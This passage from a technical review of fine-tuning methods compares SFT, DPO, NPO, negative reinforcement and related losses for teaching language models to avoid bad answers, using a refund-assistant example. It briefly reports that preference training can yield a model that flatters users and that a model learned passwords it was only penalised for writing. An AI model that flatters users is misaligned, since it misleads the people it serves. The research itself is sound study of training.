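A developer can also use bad answers without directly lowering their probability. *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, CVPR 2025) presents a way to do this for models that answer questions about images.

The method starts with a mistaken answer from the model being trained and a correct reference answer. A language model such as GPT-4 compares the two, finds the errors and writes new questions with correct answers. For example, if the model being trained mistook a travel book for a recipe book, the new data would include "Is this a recipe book?" with the answer "No". The model then trains on the reference answer and the new questions and answers using ordinary SFT.

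Zhu and colleagues tested this method on LLaVA-1.5, an open model, with 10,000 training examples from each of three datasets. They compared it with SFT on the reference answers, with DPO using the reference answers as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected, and with two other preference methods, SeVa and SIMA. The table gives the total improvement on groups of three benchmarks for one of the datasets.

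| Method | Visual questions | Comprehension | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −1.8 | +0.4 | +5.1 |
| DPO | +0.5 | +3.0 | +1.3 |
| SeVa | +0.1 | +2.4 | +5.8 |
| SIMA | +1.5 | +2.2 | +9.6 |
| SFT with corrections | +2.3 | +4.6 | +11.8 |

Across the three datasets, SFT with corrections had the best total in eight of nine cases. This is good evidence that a model can learn from mistakes without a negative gradient. The training targets were all correct answers, but the bad answers determined which questions those targets addressed. The shop could do the same by adding the question "Is there a form that extends the refund period to 90 days?" and the answer "No, refunds end after 30 days."

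The comparison is not quite equal, because GPT-4 added new text and marked where each answer went wrong, while a preference pair shows only which answer is worse. Zhu and colleagues also report that the preference methods were still better at reducing the very worst responses. The result is therefore less encouraging for the shop, whose otherwise good assistant occasionally gives a bad reply.

### Any answer but one

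The shop mainly needs to know whether a specific bad answer disappears. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, from October 2026, measures something close to this with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be acceptable, but recent models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of the cases where they had answered the ordinary question correctly.

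The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on about 15,000 such prompts. SFT trained the model to imitate an acceptable-looking alternative, which the researchers borrowed from another question of the same type. DPO trained it to prefer that alternative to the original answer. Unlikelihood training used only the original, bad answer and penalised the model for it.

| Training | Answer changed | New answer of the right type | Diversity |
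|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% |
| SFT | 96.8% | 100.0% | 8.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 54.0% | 75.2% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 42.8% | 73.6% |

Diversity is the share of answers other than the most common one for each type of question. After SFT, a single stock answer therefore made up about 92% of the answers on average. Giving the stock answer worked well unless it was the one to avoid. Imitation made the mistake more common in the cases where the model was already most likely to make it. When the original answer was also the model's most common answer to negated questions, the share of changed answers fell from 34.2% before SFT to 18.8% after it.

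DPO removed the original answer every time, but more than half of its replacements were the wrong type of answer, such as something other than a city when a city was needed. On five benchmarks that the training data did not cover, DPO changed 99.2% of the answers and SFT changed 86.5%, with similar side effects. An assistant trained this way might never mention the 90-day form and still tell the customer nothing useful about refunds.

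The researchers' own method avoided most of these problems. It measures how the word "not" already shifts the model's predictions, exaggerates that shift until another answer is clearly more likely than the original, and trains the model to match the result. This changed 96.6% of the answers, kept 99.9% of the new ones within the right type and preserved most of their diversity. The method doesn't need preference pairs, but it still uses the original answer to set the size of the shift.

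### The bad answer, the loss and the tuning

When DPO beats SFT on the same data, the bad answers may have supplied useful information, the DPO loss may have been better suited to the task, or the researchers may have tuned DPO more successfully. The two-copy design alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

Reversing the pairs in the heading experiment changed only the order of the answers and kept the loss the same. The work on vision-language models kept the SFT loss and added information from the bad answers. Both experiments suggest that this information matters, but they don't show how much the negative gradient would add if SFT had the same information.

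DPO also differs from SFT in ways unrelated to bad answers. It measures every change against a reference model, which ordinary SFT does not use. The lack of a reference model could explain part of the damage when Llama imitated weak answers. Zhu and colleagues found that adding a penalty for moving away from the reference model improved their version of SFT further. In the negation study, every method included a penalty for changing the answers to ordinary questions, and SFT lowered the average score for general ability by only about one point.

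It is hard to tune DPO and SFT equally well. In the experiment on weak UltraFeedback answers, Geng and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.0000007 for DPO and from 0.000001 to 0.00005 for SFT. Searching separately for each method is sensible because the losses have different scales. But SFT with a low enough learning rate would leave the model almost unchanged, with a score near 63.9, so the fall to 56.1 partly reflects the range of settings they tried. In their comparison of SFT and DPO across Qwen models, they also reported the best DPO result from several choices of rejected answer, and SFT had no equivalent choice.

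The negation study instead used the same learning rate, 0.0001, and two passes through the data for every method. This prevents extra tuning from favouring one method, but the shared settings may suit SFT better than DPO. DPO might produce wrong-type answers less often with a lower learning rate or fewer passes.

To separate the explanations, the shop would need more than two copies of its assistant. It could train one on the correct replies, another on those replies with a penalty for diverging from the reference model, a third with added questions about the assistant's mistakes, and a fourth with DPO. It would need to tune each copy's settings separately, with the same number of attempts for each. It would then count how often each copy mentions the 90-day form and how often it gives the correct rule, over enough conversations to detect a rare mistake.

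## Experiments that use bad answers without pairing them

Researchers have tried to separate the effect of bad answers from the effect of pairing them with good ones. They have trained models with only penalties for bad answers, with labelled good and bad answers, and with good answers that passed a check.

### Penalising wrong answers alone

Mathematics suits these experiments because a program can check the final answer. The model writes several solutions to each problem, each correct solution gets a reward of +1 and each wrong one gets −1, and reinforcement learning uses these rewards to adjust the model. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split this training into positive sample reinforcement, which uses only the correct solutions, and negative sample reinforcement, which uses only the wrong ones.

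For a solution with reward $R$ and $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$-R \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the solution is wrong, one step changes the score $a_v$ of each token $v$ in the vocabulary in proportion to

$$\Delta a_v \propto \begin{cases} -\,p_y(1-p_y) & \text{if } v = y \\ +\,p_v\,p_y & \text{if } v \neq y \end{cases}$$

where $y$ is the token that the model wrote. A correct solution reverses the signs.

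In the refund example, the reply opens with "No", "Yes" or "Sorry". The table shows the effect of a step of size one on a correct reply that begins with "No", and of a step on a wrong reply that begins with "Yes".

| First token | Before | After reinforcing "No" | After penalising "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.500 | 0.594 | 0.560 |
| Yes | 0.300 | 0.239 | 0.235 |
| Sorry | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.205 |

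Both steps make "Yes" less likely by about the same amount. But reinforcing "No" also makes "Sorry" less likely, though it can begin an equally good reply, while penalising "Yes" makes "Sorry" slightly more likely. The penalty would also raise the probability of a different bad opening, such as one that leads to an invented 60-day form. Because the model keeps writing new answers during training, it would be penalised for that form too if it began to appear.

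These are single steps on single answers, but the two kinds of training are the same when averaged over everything the model might write. If the model answers correctly with probability $P$, positive reinforcement maximises $P$ and negative reinforcement minimises $1-P$, so both follow the same gradient. Any difference in results must come from how training estimates and follows that gradient. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem. A correct method that the model rarely uses will often be missing from those eight, and each step on the correct solutions that were sampled makes it rarer. Steps on wrong solutions tend to make it more likely.

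Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH. They compared learning from only correct solutions and learning from only wrong ones with PPO and GRPO, two standard algorithms that use both. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO replaces that network with statistics from a group of answers to the same prompt (*Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, 2026). The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one attempt was correct. AIME 2025 is a competition with harder problems than MATH.

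| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions, plus correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

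With one attempt at each MATH problem, training with penalties alone raised the score by 12.5 points, compared with 10.9 for training on correct solutions alone and 13.4 for PPO. The differences are larger with many attempts. With four attempts, the model trained on correct solutions alone already scored lower than the untrained model, at 81.6% compared with 83.7%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability, dropped quickly during training, while training with penalties alone kept entropy close to its original level. The AIME results are less certain because the competition has only 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% and 50.0% is a single problem.

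A support assistant sends each customer one reply, so the first column, where the methods' results are close, matters most to the shop. The shop would also need an automatic check for every new reply, which is harder to build for refund advice than for arithmetic.

Penalties seem to have worked partly by releasing abilities that the model had already learned. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length, switched off. Penalties alone brought its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it achieves when thinking, while correct solutions alone did not improve it.

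Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training with only penalties for wrong solutions, and adding the correct solutions at a tenth of the weight prevented this. Most of the evidence also comes from Qwen models, which are unusually good at mathematics for their size. The penalties may work differently when training includes both kinds of solution. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* finds that in PPO and GRPO they mainly offset the positive updates, whereas on their own they steer a model towards stable targets.

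### Why a penalty needs a limit

Zhu and colleagues' method limits the penalty by sampling new answers from the model. A mistake that the model makes once in a thousand answers is penalised about that often. A shop with a fixed list of bad replies lacks this limit, because each pass through the data penalises every reply on the list, however improbable it has become.

The simplest way to penalise a list of bad answers is to reverse the SFT gradient, which researchers call gradient ascent. This minimises each answer's log-probability, which has no lower limit, so the loss can always fall further. The gradient does not shrink away as an answer becomes less likely, so even an answer that the model has effectively stopped giving keeps changing the parameters. The model also relies on those parameters for its grammar and correct answers, so these get worse too.

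Researchers have studied this mostly in unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen part of its training data. In *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), gradient ascent soon reduced a model to gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), takes the DPO loss and deletes the preferred answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

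This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the bad answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.54 after the answer's log-probability has fallen by 10, and 0.013 after it has fallen by 50. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, NPO moves the parameters far more slowly than gradient ascent does, over a distance proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps rather than to the number itself.

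Negative preference optimisation (NPO) was tested on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. The researchers took a version of Llama 2 that had learned all 200 biographies, tried to make it forget some of them using different methods, and compared the results with a model that had never seen those biographies. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed a statistical test of similarity to the comparison model. At 10%, the only method that passed while largely preserving the model's other abilities was NPO combined with supervised fine-tuning on the remaining biographies.

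The SFT term protected general ability, and it also improved forgetting as Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2. They suspect that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. They gave SFT five times the weight of NPO to forget half of the authors, and twelve times to forget 90%.

Unlearning also has a different goal from the shop's. When asked about a forgotten author, the model trained with NPO and SFT gave fluent but false answers in the same style as the originals. That is close to ideal for unlearning, since a model that never read the biography would also guess. But the shop would be no better off if its assistant forgot the 90-day form and described another invented form instead.

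A model can learn some of the text it is penalised for writing. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) built a training set in which passwords appeared only in examples that discouraged a small Pythia model from writing them. The model still guessed the passwords 13% more often than chance. The set-up was artificial and the effect small, but the result is a reason to keep real secrets out of lists of bad answers.

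### Bad answers against the model's own

Duan, Yi and colleagues wanted to use people's judgements of harmful answers without relying on the answers those people preferred. In one popular safety dataset, they found, the preferred answers were only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones, and some were toxic. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) introduces distributional dispreference optimisation, which compares each bad answer with $K$ answers that the model writes itself. In terms of DPO's implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$, and with the settings that Duan and colleagues used, the loss is

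$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\hat r_\theta(x,y_i) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\right)$$

The first term keeps the model's own answers probable, which prevents the collapse that gradient ascent causes. The logistic function weakens the penalty as the gap grows, as in DPO. Nobody has to judge the model's answers, and averaging over eleven of them dilutes the effect of any harmful one.

The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, and scored its answers with two reward models. Lower harmfulness and higher helpfulness are better.

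| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 |
| SFT on preferred human-labelled answers | −0.35 | −12.18 |
| Gradient ascent on rejected answers | 1.21 | −12.01 |
| Penalty only, in the form of NPO | −0.91 | −13.49 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 |
| DPO, model's own answers preferred to rejected ones | −2.97 | −11.88 |
| Distributional dispreference optimisation | −4.27 | −13.17 |
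| The same, without instructions for the model's own answers | 1.09 | −12.45 |

Penalising the bad answers alone reduced harmfulness about as much as DPO on human-labelled pairs, and more than SFT did. Comparing the bad answers with the model's own answers reduced it much further.

Much of the benefit came from additional instructions, including moral ones, that Duan and colleagues gave the model when it wrote its comparison answers. Without these instructions, harmfulness fell only from 1.36 to 1.09, as the last row shows. This fits the cancellation in Pan and colleagues' study, since raising the probability of answers sampled from the model's ordinary distribution has no effect on average. The instructions made the sampled answers better than the ordinary ones, and training then taught the model to give better answers without the instructions. So the method had a source of good answers,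 even though people labelled only bad ones.

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the full method also made the model less helpful than it was before training, as measured by the reward model.

### Imitating answers that carry labels

A developer can also show the model bad answers without penalising them. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) combines a question, a bad answer and a good answer into one text, with the answers labelled "Bad" and "Good". It fine-tunes a model on such texts with the ordinary likelihood loss, leaving the labels out of the loss. When someone uses the model, the prompt ends with "Good", and the model continues with the kind of answer that followed this label in training.

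The two answers are often similar, so the model could learn to copy the earlier one instead of improving on it. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues randomly hid up to 5% of the preceding tokens. They also varied the wording and order of the labels, so that in some texts the worse answer came last.

The experiment compared this method with several others on summaries of Reddit posts, starting from GPT-J and OPT and using 75 human judges. One of the alternatives, conditional SFT, trains on single answers, each with a label in front.

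| Compared with | Chain of Hindsight preferred | Other method preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 57.5% | 19.9% | 22.6% |
| SFT on good answers | 44.0% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Conditional SFT | 42.3% | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| SFT with an unlikelihood penalty | 61.7% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| RLHF | 45.3% | 30.8% | 24.0% |

Chain of Hindsight beat SFT by 15.8 points and conditional SFT by 12.7. The judges did not compare SFT with conditional SFT, but these margins suggest that labelled bad answers helped only a little on their own, and that showing the model two answers to the same question helped more. The unlikelihood penalty did about as badly as no training, perhaps because it also applied to words that good and bad summaries share.

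This is still imitation. Every target in the loss is text that the model learns to reproduce, and no term lowers the probability of a bad answer. The label only changes what the model is imitating. By Bayes' rule, the distribution that it should learn after the label "Good" is

$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

In the example where A is the correct reply, B is the 90-day form and C is everything else, suppose that C is acceptable. After the label "Good", the probabilities of A, B and C should change from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.29, 0 and 0.71. A model that imitated only A and C in those proportions, without labels, would have the same target, so with unlimited data the examples marked "Bad" would add nothing. With limited data, they can help the model learn what separates good replies from bad ones. If the shop marked replies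 about the form as bad, its assistant could learn to associate mentioning the form with that label, even for products that no good reply covers.

Labelled imitation therefore contradicts the broad claim that imitation cannot teach a model what to avoid, but not the narrower claim that imitating good answers alone cannot do so, because its training data includes bad answers. It also carries a risk that penalising bad answers avoids, since the model gets better at writing them and relies on the label to keep them separate from good ones.

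Researchers have applied the same idea to toxic text in pretraining and to agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues put a prefix on each recorded attempt at a task to mark the failures. Without such prefixes, developers would usually discard failed attempts, along with any sound steps in them.

Some steps in a wrong solution can be worth keeping, but a method that penalises the whole solution for its final answer penalises those steps too. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on 19,000 long solutions that all ended in a wrong answer, without penalising any of them. The resulting model scored 31.67 points higher on AIME 2024 than Qwen's own instruction-tuned model, which scored 10. Across benchmarks, it was only 5% to 10% behind a model trained on the same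 number of correct solutions. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) also finds that training on wrong reasoning can help with kinds of problem outside the training data.

### A supervised loss for wrong answers

Goldberg wrote in 2023 that supervised learning allows only positive feedback. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, derived a supervised loss that uses wrong answers, which they call negative-aware fine-tuning. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly with probability $r$. Its answers are then a mixture of its correct answers, with distribution $\pi^+$, and its wrong ones, with distribution $\pi^-$:

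$$\pi_{\text{old}} = r\,\pi^+ + (1-r)\,\pi^-$$

The developer wants a model of $\pi^+$. Once $r$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are fixed, any such model implies a model of $\pi^-$, and the developer can fit that to the wrong answers by maximum likelihood. If $\rho$ is the ratio of an answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the old one, the losses are

$$-\log \rho \ \text{ if correct}, \qquad -\log\frac{1 - r\rho}{1-r} \ \text{ if wrong}$$

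Making a wrong answer more probable under $\pi^-$ makes it less probable under the model the developer keeps. In the refund example $r$ is 0.7, so the loss for the 90-day form starts at zero and cannot fall below $\log 0.3$, or about −1.2. Training pushes against the 90-day form less as that form becomes rare, which is how this method avoids collapse. Chen and colleagues also limit the penalty when a wrong answer becomes more probable, and found that too large a penalty made the model worse.

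They proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training on the wrong answers alone recovers $\pi^+$ exactly. The wrong answers then carry the same information as the correct ones, provided the developer also knows how the model behaved before this training and how often it was right.

The method is also closely related to reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues proved that their loss, with suitable weights on the questions, has the same gradient as GRPO when the data are strictly on-policy. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If nine of ten replies are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about 0.33 and the wrong one gets −3. Whether the loss includes wrong answers therefore matters more here than whether the training is supervised or reinforcement learning.

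Researchers measured how much bad answers contribute by comparing a method that uses them with one that discards them. Each score is the average of six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Correct answers only | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| Negative-aware fine-tuning | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |

Correct answers alone account for about four fifths of the improvement in both models. The wrong answers added 3.4 points to the smaller model and 6.4 to the larger one. Chen and colleagues speculate that a larger model already memorises well, so learning from mistakes becomes the bottleneck. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

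### Keeping only the answers that pass

The second row of that table shows filtered sampling, also called rejection sampling or RAFT. The model writes several answers to each question, a checker discards the wrong ones, the model trains on the rest with SFT, and the cycle repeats. A perfect fit to the answers that pass would remove every mistake in one round. In the refund example, that fit gives the same probabilities as the "Good" label (0.29, 0 and 0.71).

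Filtering still uses information about bad answers, because the checker has to recognise them, but it leaves them out of the loss. This makes the training signal weak when a mistake is rare. If one reply in a thousand mentions the 90-day form, filtering removes that reply and leaves 999 that the assistant would have written anyway.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how close filtering comes to reinforcement learning in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They tuned each method separately and averaged accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks. RAFT++ is filtered sampling with two corrections from PPO. One reweights answers that an earlier version of the model wrote, and the other limits how far each batch can change the model. Reinforce is the basic algorithm that gives correct answers a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1.

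| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

On the Qwen model, the best method that never trains on wrong answers came within 0.2 points of GRPO and beat PPO and iterative DPO. Adding corrections from PPO to plain RAFT raised its score by 3.8 points. If Xiong and colleagues had compared only plain RAFT with GRPO, they might have attributed the full four-point gap to training on wrong answers.

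RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about a hundred iterations and GRPO overtook it. Its entropy had fallen sharply by then, so the model was trying fewer ways of solving each problem and had less to learn from. To test this explanation, Xiong and colleagues loosened the limit on how much a batch could raise a token's probability, which keeps entropy higher. The Llama model then did better late in training, though it was still not trained on any wrong answers. Training on wrong answers therefore seems to help partly by keeping the model's answers varied, which a developer can also do in other ways.

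This may explain why Chen and colleagues found a larger gap. They trained for about 5,000 gradient steps, and the gap in their larger model widened as training went on.

Xiong and colleagues found that some wrong answers did harm. Reinforce improved most when they removed problems to which every sampled answer was wrong, while removing problems with only correct answers made little difference. GRPO ignores both kinds automatically, because every reward then equals the group's average. Zhu and colleagues' penalties worked even though they included problems with no correct answer. The difference may be due to the models, since Xiong and colleagues ran these tests on the Llama model, which started at 13.1%. A penalty moves probability to the model's next most likely answers, and for a weak model those are often wrong too.

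### Are prohibitions easier to specify than preferences?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* draws a general principle from results like these. It argues that people cannot fully specify what they prefer, because the best answer depends on who is asking and why, and on qualities that affect one another. For example, the right amount of detail depends on how much the reader already knows. A choice between two answers records very little of this, and may mostly record something simpler, such as which answer agrees with the user. Training on such choices then produces a model that flatters users.

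Prohibitions are supposed to be different because a reviewer can check each one separately, without relying on taste, such as whether an answer contains a false statement or instructions for a weapon. Each prohibition rules out some answers, and later prohibitions do not allow them again. After enough prohibitions, according to the paper, almost any answer that remains is acceptable. The paper compares this with Karl Popper's point that one counterexample refutes a general claim, while no number of confirming cases proves it.

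Some evidence supports the premise that people identify bad answers more reliably. When Duan and colleagues kept the human-labelled bad answers but replaced the preferred ones with the model's own, DPO reduced harmfulness much more. However, the model's answers were also more numerous and came with the extra instructions. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that in one phase of training, each additional bad example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional good one. The most useful bad examples were near misses, but someone who can produce a near miss usually knows the right answer.

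The refund policy shows the difficulty with specification. To reject the 90-day answer, a reviewer must know that refunds end after 30 days, and could then write the correct reply just as easily. The shop also can't list every false period. It could prohibit any period other than 30 days, but that rule already contains the correct answer. Prohibitions save more work when people can recognise an error without knowing what should replace it, as with abuse or a leaked password.

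Ruling out more answers also doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are good. An assistant that answered every question with "I can't help with that" would break none of the paper's example prohibitions. A rule against needless refusals would exclude it, but applying that rule means judging what would have helped the customer, which reintroduces preferences.

Another problem with the argument is that a trained model differs from a list of rules. Adding a rule never permits what an earlier one forbade, but a training step against one answer raises the probability of others, possibly including some the model had learned to avoid. This effect can be severe with gradient ascent.

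The experiments that the paper cites are weaker evidence than they seem, because they also drew on good answers. Zhu and colleagues' penalties relied on a checker that had the correct answers, and long training needed some positive reinforcement. Zhang and colleagues' hardest cases needed supervised fine-tuning on good data. Duan and colleagues' method learned from answers written under moral instructions, and KTO trains on desirable answers as well as undesirable ones. Rewarding correct solutions and penalising wrong ones also have the same gradient on average, so the success of penalties in mathematics cannot show that negative information is inherently better than positive information.

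The paper also predicts that more capable models will have learned more about what to leave out, and so will give shorter, denser answers. It mentions informal observations of Anthropic's models but reports no measurements. Shorter answers would be poor evidence anyway, because Tajwar and colleagues' experiments showed that ordinary preference pairs can also teach a model to be brief.

Despite its more sweeping title, the paper proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and consistency, and keeping preferences for helpfulness, creativity and tone. A further test by Duan and colleagues fits this division. When they added better examples of good answers to their method in training Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, harmfulness barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, but helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78.

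## Measurements of where probability goes during training

Final scores show whether a model improved, but not which answers became more or less likely during training. To measure this, a researcher can choose some answers beforehand and record their log-probabilities at regular intervals. The shop could track its correct 30-day reply, the reply about the 90-day form and a few replies that appear nowhere in its data.

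### Rejected answers during ordinary fine-tuning

Before they designed ORPO, Hong and colleagues ran a small pilot on HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations in which people chose the better of two replies. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, an open model with 350 million parameters, on only the preferred answers, and also recorded the log-probabilities of the rejected ones. Both kinds became more probable, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the preferred ones. Hong and colleagues think the model was learning to write dialogue in general.

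Ren and Sutherland (2024) later confirmed this rise in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, but found that it is temporary. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and some small Qwen models, on 5,000 preferred answers from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probabilities of several kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. The log-probability of the preferred answers kept rising, while that of the rejected answers rose slightly and then fell. In the three-answer example with an overlap of 0.8, the probability of the 90-day form likewise climbs from 0.30 to about 0.40 before it drops.

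Ren and Sutherland explain the curve by the two effects in that example. Training on an answer makes similar responses more likely and all others less likely. The upward effect weakens as the model learns the preferred answer, and eventually the downward effect is stronger. To isolate the downward effect, they tracked random strings of English words, which resemble no real answer, and found that their probability fell from the start.

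The probability of a wrong answer kept rising throughout training if that answer was correct for a different question in the training set. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one way fine-tuning causes hallucination, because the model may use a phrase or a fact from the answer to another question. If the shop's thousand replies include one about a 90-day warranty, SFT could make "90 days" more likely in answers about refunds.

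Many rejected answers in HH-RLHF are not mistakes, so these measurements are weaker evidence about avoiding mistakes than they seem. In one pair about removing the smell of cigarettes from a room, both replies only ask for more information, and making such a reply more probable does no harm. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a short period of SFT can make a rejected answer more probable, and that longer training on the same data usually reverses this.

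### When the preferred answer becomes less probable

Preference training often makes even the preferred answers less probable. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Several groups had observed the effect by 2024, when Razin, Malladi and colleagues named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers both fall during training.

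Other researchers had blamed falls in the preferred answer's probability on the length of the answers, competition between training examples, the model's limited capacity or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues designed a test without most of these complications. The model reads a statement and says whether it agrees, using a single token. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on one prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the ten prompts.

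| Model | Preferred and rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "no"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
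| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to variants of the preferred token, such as the same word without a capital letter. Razin and colleagues call this benign. Llama still agreed with the statement after the probability of its preferred token fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When the two tokens were close in meaning, much of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning, which Razin and colleagues call catastrophic. Training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes".

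Skipping the SFT stage or replacing DPO with IPO gave similar results, so the effect requires neither the SFT stage nor DPO's particular loss.

### Why similar answers cause trouble

A language model turns the text so far into a vector $h$, called a hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, $W_z$, called its unembedding, and the token's score is the inner product of the two. If an update moves $h$ so as to widen the gap between the preferred token $y^+$ and the rejected token $y^-$, the scores change by

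$$\Delta a_z = \eta\; W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$$

This is the pairwise rule from the three-answer example, with unembeddings as the feature vectors. Every token whose unembedding points in the same direction as the difference $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$ gains probability, even if the token doesn't resemble the preferred one.

Suppose each unembedding is a single number that measures how negative a word is: 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Subtracting the unembedding of "Never" from that of "No" gives −1, which points towards "Yes". A step of size 0.5 in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 1, and raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5.

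| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Never | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.55 |

"No" was six times as likely as "Never" before training and is now about ten times as likely, as the loss requires, but the most likely answer is now "Yes".

Real unembeddings have thousands of dimensions, and nobody chose them to measure negativity. However, they tend to encode meaning as directions, and Razin and colleagues found that the difference between two tokens' unembeddings often had a large component unrelated to the preferred token. Their theorems also cover updates to the unembeddings, but treat every hidden embedding as a free parameter, which simplifies a real network considerably.

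For answers of several tokens, the hidden embeddings matter too. Razin and colleagues summarise their effect in the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \Bigl\langle \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}},\; \sum_{k'} h_{x,\,y^-_{<k'}} \Bigr\rangle - \Bigl\| \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}} \Bigr\|^2$$

To compute the score, a developer adds up the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and does the same for the rejected answer. The score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly and, according to the theory, that the preferred answer will lose more probability.

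The minus sign makes more sense in a general result from Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. One small DPO step changes the log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \ell^+ \approx C\,\bigl(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+\!\cdot g^-\bigr), \qquad \Delta \ell^- \approx C\,\bigl(g^+\!\cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2\bigr)$$

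where $C$ is positive. The preferred answer becomes less probable if the inner product exceeds the squared length of its own gradient. The CHES score tests the same condition, with sums of hidden embeddings in place of gradients.

Three sets of numbers, with $C = 1$, show what can happen:

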